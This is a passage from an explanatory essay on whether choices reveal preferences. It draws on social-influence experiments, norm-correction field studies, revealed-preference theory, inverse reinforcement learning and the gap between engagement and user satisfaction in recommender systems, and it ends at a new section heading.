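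A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose that the hours Ruth runs each week depend on the hours of sport she did at school and on her colleagues, in one of two ways:

A: her running = her school sport + half of her colleagues' average running

B: her running = her school sport + her colleagues' average school sport

Under A, Ruth copies what her colleagues do now. Under B, their current running doesn't affect her, but colleagues who did a lot of sport at school are good company for a runner. Suppose the office averaged two hours of school sport and Ruth did one. Under A, average running must be four hours, because 2 + half of 4 = 4, and Ruth runs 1 + half of 4 = 3 hours. Under B, average running is 2 + 2 = 4 hours, and Ruth runs 1 + 2 = 3. The two explanations give the same figures for every person in every office.

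A manager who wants to encourage exercise would get different results under A and B. If a new scheme directly adds an hour to everyone's running, the average rises from four hours to five under B, but to six under A, because people also respond to each other's extra running.

Random assignment removes some of these problems. Dartmouth College assigned first-year students to rooms at random, so the economist Bruce Sacerdote could study room-mates who had not chosen each other. He found in 2001 that they influenced each other's grades and whether they joined a fraternity, but not which subject they specialised in. Even so, room-mates share the same surroundings and influence each other at the same time. An experimenter can avoid both difficulties by randomly varying what people see of others' choices and making sure influence runs in only one direction.

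### Eight histories of the same songs

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with pop music. They wanted to know why hits sell many times more than the average song, even though experts can rarely predict them. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. A visitor picked a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and then decided whether to download it for free.

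The website randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so the worlds served as eight separate trials with the same songs and the same kind of audience. The researchers used each song's popularity in the independent group, where visitors couldn't influence one another, as their measure of its quality.

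They ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column, and visitors who could see the counts found the most downloaded songs at the top. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. They measured unpredictability by comparing a song's share of downloads in each pair of worlds and averaging the differences. For the independent group, they split the visitors at random into two halves and compared those. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, give the figures:

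| | Gini coefficient | Average difference in a song's share |
|---|---|---|
| Random grid, no counts | 0.25 | 0.5 points |
| Random grid, counts visible | 0.35 | 0.8 points |
| Column, no counts | 0.20 | 0.4 points |
| Column sorted by popularity, counts visible | 0.51 | 1.3 points |

A difference of 1.3 percentage points is large here, because the average share among the 48 songs is only 2.1 per cent. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one of the worlds and 40th in another.

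Salganik and colleagues concluded that experts fail to predict hits because a market with social influence does more than add up the preferences that people already have. It is less clear that the visitors' own preferences changed. They chose alone and anonymously, so they had little reason to seek approval or status, and the download counts most likely influenced them through learning. Krumme and colleagues argue that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their simulation, which was based on this assumption, produced a Gini coefficient of 0.52 for the sorted column, almost exactly the figure from the experiment. The median visitor played just one song, so a count that influenced that choice largely determined which song she could download.

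The simulation is only indirect evidence, since a different assumption might have fitted as well. Krumme and colleagues also point out that, among visitors who saw no counts, songs with inviting titles were no more likely than others to be downloaded once played, but this cannot show what effect the counts had. A more direct test would check whether people gave the same song more stars in the worlds where it was popular.

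Visitors were also more likely to click on songs near the top of the column, even when the order was random, so sorting by popularity gave the leading songs a second advantage. Kanwal and Tran think digital platforms spread preferences in much the same way, through patterned exposure more than persuasion.

Luck might not have averaged out with a larger audience. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation to 100,000 plays, the differences between worlds almost disappeared without download counts, but remained at about 0.8 points with them. Song quality still had some effect. In 2008 Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through a similar experiment, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many of these songs kept their new popularity, but the best songs gradually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

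### One random vote

In 2013, Muchnik and Aral, with Sean Taylor, tested social influence on a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments a fake up-vote, a fake down-vote or no fake vote. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up, and these comments ended with scores 25 per cent higher on average. Because the fake votes were random, they did not depend on how good the comments were.

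*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that fake down-votes attracted more down-votes but also an even larger number of up-votes, so the final scores hardly differed from those of untouched comments. Readers followed the fake up-votes on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT or general news.

Up-votes could raise a comment's score either by changing readers' opinions or by attracting generous readers to vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says that these explanations were very hard to separate. The researchers could do it because the same people voted on many comments. They found little sign that fake votes attracted a different type of voter, but the same groups of readers gave a larger proportion of up-votes. Taylor concludes that changes of opinion explain at least part of the effect.

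The opinion a vote expresses is not always about whether the voter likes the comment. A reader who up-votes a comment to cancel out an unfair down-vote may be expressing a view about what score it deserves, even if she finds it dull.

### Public agreement and private liking

When other people are in the room, fear of disapproval becomes a more likely explanation. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who answered alone almost never made a mistake. But Asch seated each student with assistants posing as students, who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The students went along with the wrong answer about 37 per cent of the time, and around three-quarters did so at least once. In 2023 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found a rate of 33 per cent, which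 fell to 25 per cent when they paid people for correct answers.

Some of the students in Asch's experiment told him they had known the right answer but had not wanted to stand out, which is called compliance. Others had started to doubt their own eyes and treated the group's answers as evidence. Because Asch asked about the length of lines, the experiment shows how far people will go to agree in public, but not whether a group changes what they like.

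Researchers usually test for private acceptance of a group's view by asking people again in private, but this may not be enough. *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value* (Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell, 2011) cites a review of nearly 100 studies in which people agreed with others as much when they answered anonymously as in public. They may have accepted the group's view, or they may have kept obeying norms even when no one was watching.

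Zaki and colleagues therefore used brain scans. They asked 14 young men to rate the attractiveness of 180 women's faces from 1 to 7. After most ratings, the men saw an invented number that they believed was the average rating by several hundred other men. For some faces this number was two or three points above the man's own rating, and for others two or three points below. Half an hour later, the men rated all the faces again in a scanner, without seeing the invented averages.

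Zaki and colleagues then compared faces that the men had at first rated about equally. Ratings rose by 0.10 points on average if the other men had supposedly rated the face higher, and fell by 0.33 if they had supposedly rated it lower. Two brain regions, the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, also responded more strongly to the faces with the higher group ratings. The same regions responded when the men won money in a separate task. Zaki and colleagues argue that someone who was only saying what others expected would have no reason to show this difference in brain response between the faces. *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects* (Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar result with 28 adults and music. Two expert reviewers' opinions of a song affected the response in a reward region when people received a token for that song.

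The pleasure of agreeing with others cannot explain the result with faces, since the men disagreed with the group in both conditions. Regression to the mean, which also complicates experiments on conditioning, is a more serious concern. A man who gives a face an unusually low rating will probably see a higher group average, but his next rating would be expected to rise even if the group had no influence on him. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* warns that this rise can look like conformity. Zaki and colleagues removed most of the problem by comparing faces with similar first ratings. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* later corrected for it and still found that six-year-olds' ratings had moved towards those of their peers a day later.

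Fourteen men are too few for a precise estimate, and activity in these brain regions reflects surprise and other events as well as liking. Still, the scans and the delayed ratings together make it likely that a group's opinion can slightly change how attractive something seems to a person, at least for a short time.

### Hiding a preference

People who comply may hide what they want so well that nobody knows what the majority thinks. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for when social pressure leads people to express a different preference in public than they hold in private. In his account, a person weighs the discomfort of hiding her view against the punishment for stating it. Punishment becomes less likely as more people speak out, so each person has a threshold for how many others must speak out before she does.

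Kuran used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Imagine ten people who all dislike their government, with these thresholds:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10

The first person protests whatever the others do. Nobody else will join a single protester, so the government looks popular. Now suppose one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly bolder and needs to see only one protester. She joins, which makes two protesters, so the other person with a threshold of 2 joins as well. That brings in the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. A visitor would think people had turned against the government overnight, though all ten felt the same about it throughout.

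Private preferences can change too, over a longer period. Kuran argued that when people hide their objections to the government, a generation that grows up without hearing them may sincerely support it.

### Did the Saudi men change their minds?

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for a hidden majority of this kind in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final say. They invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to sessions of 30 in Riyadh. The men in each session came from the same area and knew, on average, 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

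The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Among men who had not seen the figure, 23 per cent chose the service. Seeing it raised the share by 9 percentage points. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support, among whom sign-ups rose from 21 to about 33 per cent.

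Three to five months later, interviewers telephoned the men and reached about three-quarters of them. Among those who had not seen the figure, 6 per cent said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, and 1 per cent said their wives had had an interview for one. Among those who had seen it, these shares were 16 and 6 per cent. The study was too small to show whether more of the wives found work.

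The men might have said they supported women working only to be polite, so Bursztyn and colleagues checked their sincerity in a national survey of about 1,500 men, using a method called a list experiment. They gave some men a list of statements about other policies and gave others the same list plus the statement about women working. They asked only how many statements each man agreed with, so nobody had to reveal his view of any one statement. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of men who support women working. For example, averages of 2.0 and 2.8 would mean 80 per cent support. The survey's estimate was also 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

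The men's beliefs about what the neighbours would think changed, but most of the men's own views about women's work probably did not. Nearly nine in ten already supported it, and the effect was the same size when the researchers looked only at those men. In Hausman's terms, a man's total ranking of the gift card and the job service reversed because he now expected less disapproval if his wife worked. Similarly, Ruth switched to the school after reading that her branch might close.

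Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again, so they could not rule out that a few had been persuaded. Sign-ups also rose by about 11 points among the 65 men who had opposed women's work, but with so few men this could have been chance. Even if the increase was real, these men might have signed up only because they cared what others thought.

In two later experiments, researchers did ask again, with different results. *Norms Behind Closed Doors* (2026) reports a trial with 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá. Information about local support for working mothers corrected people's beliefs about others but didn't change their own attitudes. Even so, the men who received this information became 9 points more likely to put their wives first for a scarce career opportunity.

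*The Causal Impact of Gender Norms on Mothers' Employment Attitudes and Expectations* (Hermes, Krauß et al., 2024) surveyed 451 mothers in Germany whose children were about three. Only 17 per cent agreed that mothers of children under three should not work, but on average they guessed that 40 per cent of other mothers in their city agreed. Mothers who later learned the true figure became 6.6 points less likely to agree. They did not change their expectations about how full-time work would affect their income, well-being or children, so they had apparently not learned anything about the consequences of working. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of people internalising a norm. But some of the mothers may have already held the more liberal view and found it easier to admit once they knew it was common.

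Compliance better explains a result from Kyrgyzstan. In a study with 5,200 participants, Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025) told women how much support there was for women's political activism. This information alone did not affect political engagement, but it had a significantly larger effect when the women believed that others also knew about the support. A woman who fears disapproval has reason to care whether others know, because neighbours who think activism is unpopular may still criticise her for it.

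Hidden support is common, but it does not exist everywhere. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) found misperceptions of gender norms across 60 countries. But in the Bangladeshi villages that Iversen and colleagues studied, the average misperception was small, and much of the opposition to women working outside the home was real. Villagers with liberal views tended to overestimate how many others shared them. Telling villagers what others really think would do little to help women find work, and might discourage those with liberal views.

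### Taste and class

In all these experiments, people tended to become more like others, but status seeking can also make people set themselves apart. Bourdieu's *Distinction* (1979) is the best-known account of this. He used 1960s surveys of about 1,200 French people to show that tastes in music, food, furniture and photography varied with class. For example, teachers and artists often favoured Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers were more likely to choose *The Blue Danube*.

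Bourdieu argued that families and schools pass on cultural capital, the knowledge of art and ease with it that teachers and employers reward. Children from educated homes acquire it so early that it looks like natural good taste. It then sets them apart from people whose tastes they find vulgar. They need not be trying to impress anyone. A woman may sincerely love Bach, and this may still help her get on with the people who make hiring decisions. In this account, people internalise their class's norms at home, and status helps explain why those norms last.

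The sociologists Richard Peterson and Roger Kern used American surveys from 1982 and 1992 to test whether the upper classes keep their distance from others by liking highbrow culture and rejecting the rest. They found that people who preferred classical music and opera liked more kinds of popular music than other people did, including country and blues, and that the range of music they liked had widened over the ten years. Peterson called such people cultural omnivores.

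Bourdieu's defenders can reasonably reply that broad taste may have become a mark of education. Bethany Bryson found in 1996 that educated Americans disliked fewer kinds of music than others, but that the kinds they did reject, such as heavy metal and gospel, tended to be those with the least educated fans. On this view, taste is still linked to class, but Bourdieu's more specific picture of the exclusive connoisseur no longer holds. The reply also makes his theory harder to test, since both narrow and broad tastes can count as signs of status.

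Surveys also cannot show that anyone likes Bach because of what it signals. Educated people may simply have heard more music and learned to enjoy more of it, as Stigler and Becker would suggest. An experiment by Jonah Berger and Chip Heath, published in 2008, gives more direct evidence that people want to set themselves apart. They sold yellow charity wristbands to students in one university dormitory, and a week later sold them in a neighbouring dormitory known as studious and "geeky". Around a third of the first group then stopped wearing theirs, compared with very few in a dormitory on the other side of campus. The wristbands and the charity had not changed, so the students probably stopped to avoid looking like their neighbours.

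## Why is behaviour alone an unreliable guide to preferences?

Someone who saw only that the students had stopped wearing their wristbands might have concluded that the students had lost interest in the charity. Economists and software engineers often make such inferences, because it is much easier to record what people do than to find out why. Paul Samuelson made this approach a principle in 1938, when he proposed defining preference in terms of choice. But people's choices also depend on many things other than what they want, and we can't separate those influences from preferences using behaviour alone, however much of it we observe, without further assumptions.

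### What Samuelson's programme achieved

On Samuelson's approach, if Ruth buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference requires her choices to be consistent. If she picks X when she could have had Y, she should not pick Y on another occasion when she could have had X.

Suppose coffee costs $2 and a sandwich $4, and Ruth buys two coffees and four sandwiches for $20. She could have bought four coffees and three sandwiches for the same money. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys the four coffees and three sandwiches for $22, although her earlier basket would now cost only $16. These choices break the axiom, so no fixed ranking can explain both purchases if she prefers more food to less.

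Economists could now test whether a shopper's purchases fit a stable ranking without asking her about her feelings. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that if a shopper's recorded purchases never contradict one another, either directly or through a longer cycle of choices, some utility function fits them exactly.

Later methods also let economists predict the effects of policies no government has tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that there is little evidence from its history about lower taxes. Economists estimated Danish drivers' preferences from how they bought, kept and traded cars, then simulated other tax rates. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut emissions.

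Consistent purchases don't show that a shopper wants what she buys. If Ruth shopped from a list her mother wrote each week, her purchases could pass every test of consistency and reveal only her mother's preferences.

### Beliefs, manners and duties

Hausman's pizzeria example showed that a false belief can hide what someone prefers, and constraints can too. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a model which omits part of a traveller's situation may treat her beliefs or constraints as preferences. If Ruth takes the bus because she cannot drive, a model without data on driving licences may attribute her choice to a liking for buses.

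The economist Amartya Sen argued that the meaning of a choice can depend on the other options available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl, but would take it if there were also an orange. Adding the orange reverses her choice between the apple and nothing, which violates the Weak Axiom. Another visitor stays for tea, but goes home when the host offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about the host.

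Defenders of the axiom can redescribe the options, as Thoma did with the pizzerias, and say that taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple when another piece of fruit is left. But an observer needs to know about table manners to do this. And if economists may redescribe options whenever they like, they can make any choices look consistent, so no choices could violate the axiom.

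Sen also argued, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even though another option would leave them better off. Suppose Ruth spends her Sundays with an elderly aunt, although she would enjoy a concert more. For Sen, she is acting against her own welfare. Hausman counts moral considerations as part of a total evaluation, so he would say she prefers the visit. On either view, an app that inferred she enjoys the visits and arranged more of them to please her would make her Sundays worse.

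Some economists reply that by "preference" they mean only a summary of a pattern of choices, not a description of anyone's mind. This definition is coherent and often good enough for prediction. But if Ruth's preference for visiting her aunt just means that she visits, it gives no reason to think more visits would be good for her. A company that wants to give people what they want needs a stronger definition of "preference".

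### Four explanations for a slice of cake

Engineers face the same problem when they want a machine to work out someone's goals. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function assigns a score to each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust show that this is mathematically close to how economists estimate preferences from a series of choices, although the two fields developed their methods separately.

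In both fields, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Ruth may go to the gym because she enjoys exercise or because she enjoys being fit, and as long as exercise keeps her fit, her visits would look the same either way. An observer could tell the two apart by watching whether she still goes when exercise no longer keeps her fit, such as after an injury. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function, up to a constant.

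This remedy assumes that Ruth is good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without knowing how rational a person is. They divided the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's policy, π, which is what she does in every situation:

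p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. Suppose a café offers cake and fruit, and Ruth takes the cake. At least four explanations fit her choice.

| Explanation | Score for cake | Score for fruit | How she plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest score |
| Cake hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest score |
| Rule follower | 0 | 0 | Always takes cake, whatever the scores |
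| Tempted fruit lover | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest score, but gives in to sweet things |

Watching Ruth for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and the problem remains. For any planner *p*, they define an opposite planner, −*p*, which treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. It follows that

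(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A perfectly rational person and a perfectly anti-rational person with the opposite wants behave identically in every situation. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn that reward function into that behaviour.

The explanations call for different kinds of help. A kitchen robot should serve cake to the cake lover and fruit to the tempted fruit lover, while the rule follower doesn't care which she gets. If the robot's designers rule nothing out, it has no safe option. Suppose each food could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Ruth. If the robot serves cake when cake is worth −1 and fruit is worth 1, she gets 2 points less than she could have. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average, which is 1 point less than she could have. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no robot can guarantee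 a smaller loss, because whatever it does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually favour the simplest explanation that fits, and supposing that a woman hates cake and always acts against her own interests seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann examined this intuition using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

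By this measure, the cake hater is about as simple as the cake lover. A program that finds the lowest score is as short as one that finds the highest, and reversing the sign of every score adds almost nothing to the length. The rule follower is simpler still, because it consists of only the shortest program that reproduces Ruth's behaviour and a reward of zero. Any full explanation of that behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it cannot be much shorter than that program.

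Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account would be longer, because it would also have to specify which of Ruth's actions are mistakes. For the anchoring experiment with social security numbers, it would have to include how far the number distorted each student's price and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone rephrases the question. Two observers who knew everything about Ruth's behaviour could therefore still disagree about her biases.

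The claim about length is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A realistic account would be long, but so would any complete description of what a person does. If Ruth's actions come from her wants and her reasoning, the shortest program that reproduces her actions may have to represent both. In that case, the realistic account would be about as short as any other. An argument like theirs would also count against physics, since one could replace the laws of nature with a single law stating that everything happens as it does.

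However, this objection doesn't rule out the cake hater, who is the cake lover with two signs reversed. Predicting Ruth's order doesn't require choosing between the hater and the lover, but ordering on her behalf does.

### What a system has to assume

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They argue that nobody could learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the cake hater. Others are open to dispute. For example, people may disagree about whether someone who eats cake and regrets it would have been better off with fruit.

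Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, cite the result as a limit on what anyone can learn about preferences from observation. The proof supports only a weak limit, since it shows that an observer needs some assumptions without showing that good ones are hard to find.

Knowing how people think can help an observer infer their preferences from their behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. If she worked out the odds from the cards and called because she expected to win, she wants the money. If she called because Bob's manner suggested he had the better hand, she wants to flatter him. But to use this method on a real person, an observer must already know which brain activity represents winning, the cards or Bob.

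Most engineers instead assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually take the better option and make random mistakes. In the standard formula,

probability of cake = e^R(cake) ÷ (e^R(cake) + e^R(fruit)).

If Ruth takes cake 73 per cent of the time, her score for cake must be about 1 point higher than her score for fruit. This assumption rules out the cake hater, but it fails when a bias always pushes in the same direction. Suppose the café moves the cake next to the till, and Ruth then takes it 95 per cent of the time. The formula puts cake about 3 points ahead, as though she had come to like it much more.

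Alternatively, a program could learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports mixed results. Learning how a person plans could give a better estimate of her reward function than assuming the wrong bias. But to learn this, the program had to use an approximate model of planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. The paper recommends combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

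The assumptions may not need to be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated several biases and found that, under certain conditions, small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the estimated reward. This helps only if the model is nearly right to begin with.

People are also still learning what works for them, so their early choices can be especially misleading. Ruth might have tried three bad lunch places in her first week at the bank. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning to get it. It proves that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

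### Pensions, phones and TikTok

People may not be perfectly anti-rational, but some who prefer fruit are tempted into choosing something else. Earlier experiments showed that people may choose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected, and that social pressure can make them act against their private views. Field studies show that the gap between behaviour and preference can also be large in everyday life.

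In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had changed the default in its pension plan. New employees used to have to sign up, but from April 1998 the company enrolled them unless they opted out. Of the employees hired in the year before the change, 49 per cent had joined, compared with 86 per cent of those hired after it. Most of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the default contribution of 3 per cent of pay and the default fund, a combination very few earlier employees had chosen.

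An economist who inferred preferences from these choices would conclude that half of the earlier employees preferred not to save in the plan, but only 14 per cent of the later ones did. The two groups are unlikely to have had such different tastes. Employees may have put off a tedious decision, or they may have taken the default as advice from the company, in which case it changed their beliefs. Either way, at least 37 employees in every 100 seem to have done whatever the default was, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how much they wanted to save.

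In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether people use their phones as they plan to. In an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, they gave some participants an app for setting daily time limits on their other apps. Over 12 weeks, people who had the app spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, web browsing and YouTube, a fall of 16 per cent. A person with perfect self-control would have no use for the limits, since she could put the phone down without them. From this and other results, the economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use.

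The 22 minutes come directly from a randomised experiment, but the 31 per cent depends on a model that treats what people plan in advance as what they really want. Someone who plans to read in the evening and then enjoys watching videos instead might not agree that reading was what they really wanted.

People can also use a product they wish did not exist, even when they don't lack self-control. In a 2023 study, the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks, with real money at stake. If other students stayed on the platform, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But if most students at their university would leave with them, users were willing to pay an average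 of $28 to leave TikTok and $10 to leave Instagram.

The researchers call this a collective trap. They estimated that 64 per cent of TikTok users and 48 per cent of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. It makes sense for a student to use TikTok if her friends are on it and she would rather join them than be left out. Closing her account would not get rid of TikTok for everyone else, so the time she spends on it does not show whether she would prefer a world without it.

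### What a longer session means

Recommender systems are prone to all these problems because they usually learn from engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. According to Franklin and colleagues, companies have largely abandoned systems that use people's ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. This is a good reason only if behaviour is the right thing to predict.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take them away. They model each user as an impulsive self, which responds to each post as it appears, and a reflective self, which decides whether to visit the platform and, when the impulsive self loses interest, whether to leave. They assume that the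 platform wants only to make its users happy, so none of the harm in the model comes from greed.

In the model, *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while she is still interested, and *W* is what she would gain by spending the time on something else. After each post, she is still interested with probability *q*. The impulsive self wants one more post with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness". The reflective self's expected benefit from a visit is

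(v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p),

and the expected number of posts she sees is

1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that she values, and the second covers the time when she would like to leave but keeps scrolling. The table shows the results for *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Content | q | p | Posts seen | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
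| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

More interesting content makes the user better off and more moreish content makes her worse off, but both lengthen her visit from five posts to six, so a platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, engagement rises until her benefit reaches zero, and then she suddenly stops visiting. This fits the case of a heavy user who deletes her account. In another version of the model, however, more moreish content is also more valuable to the user's reflective self, and engagement and benefit both rise for a while before they diverge.

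A user who understands how the system works can try to correct it, but this takes effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but tends to leave other music playing for longer. Suppose calm music keeps Ruth listening for 5 songs and pop for 10. If she accepts whatever the app suggests, it gets more listening by suggesting pop. She has to turn down pop more than half the time, despite being drawn to it, before her average listening to pop falls below 5 songs and calm music becomes the better suggestion.

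These models assume the gap they describe. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown to each of 806 American users. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that each user followed, so that the comparison would account for users' own choices about whom to follow. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

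Overall, users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the recent list, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selection contained more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and reading it made users feel worse about those opponents. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. The algorithm therefore increased engagement while showing people political tweets that they were less likely to say they wanted.

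The differences in what users wanted are small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Ranking the same tweets by users' answers reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. The audit is therefore good evidence that, for one sort of content, what users engage with can differ from what they say they want. It doesn't show that the algorithm generally served people badly, or that their answers would be a better guide.

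### When can choices be trusted?

Choices have advantages as evidence of preferences. People live with the consequences of their choices, but they can tell an interviewer that they love documentaries without having to watch any. Choices can also be observed in numbers that no survey could match. Rawat and Rust describe how engineers used 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps to learn how travellers weigh distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. In an earlier study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, a similar method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of routes that were not in its training data. Even when the data fit many reward functions, some predictions are reliable because all of those functions lead to them.

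Much of the evidence that behaviour is an unreliable guide to preferences comes from behaviour itself. Allcott and his colleagues learned about self-control from the limits that people set for themselves, and the students showed that they were caught in a collective trap by how much money they would give up to escape it. A choice made at a calmer moment, or between different options, can therefore correct a misleading impression from another choice. When the two conflict, deciding which to trust requires the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

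*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), by the economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian, distinguishes revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, from normative preferences, which represent their actual interests. The two are more likely to differ when people accept a default, face a complex decision, have little experience of it, are being marketed the options, or must weigh costs and benefits that come at different times. Pension saving meets most of these conditions. One remedy is to make people choose. When one company required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its pension plan, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up to join.

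Drivers' routes are a much safer guide by these standards. A commuter picks her own route, has driven it many times and finds out within the hour whether it was slow. A video feed that plays the next clip automatically does poorly on nearly all of them. The viewer stays by doing nothing, the platform has selected each clip to hold her attention, and she enjoys it now but loses sleep later. She may have watched thousands of clips, but that experience helps less than the commuter's because she never sees how the evening would have gone if she had stopped.

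## Do surveys and reflection reveal preferences better than behaviour does?

A researcher could ask a viewer whether she wanted to watch the clips she watched, instead of just counting them. People can report wants they have no chance to act on and habits they regret. But the setting in which people are asked can also affect their answers. To compare the two kinds of evidence, researchers need to measure the same preference both ways in the same people. They have done this on a large scale for risk preference, a person's general appetite for risk.

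### Thirty-nine measures of one preference

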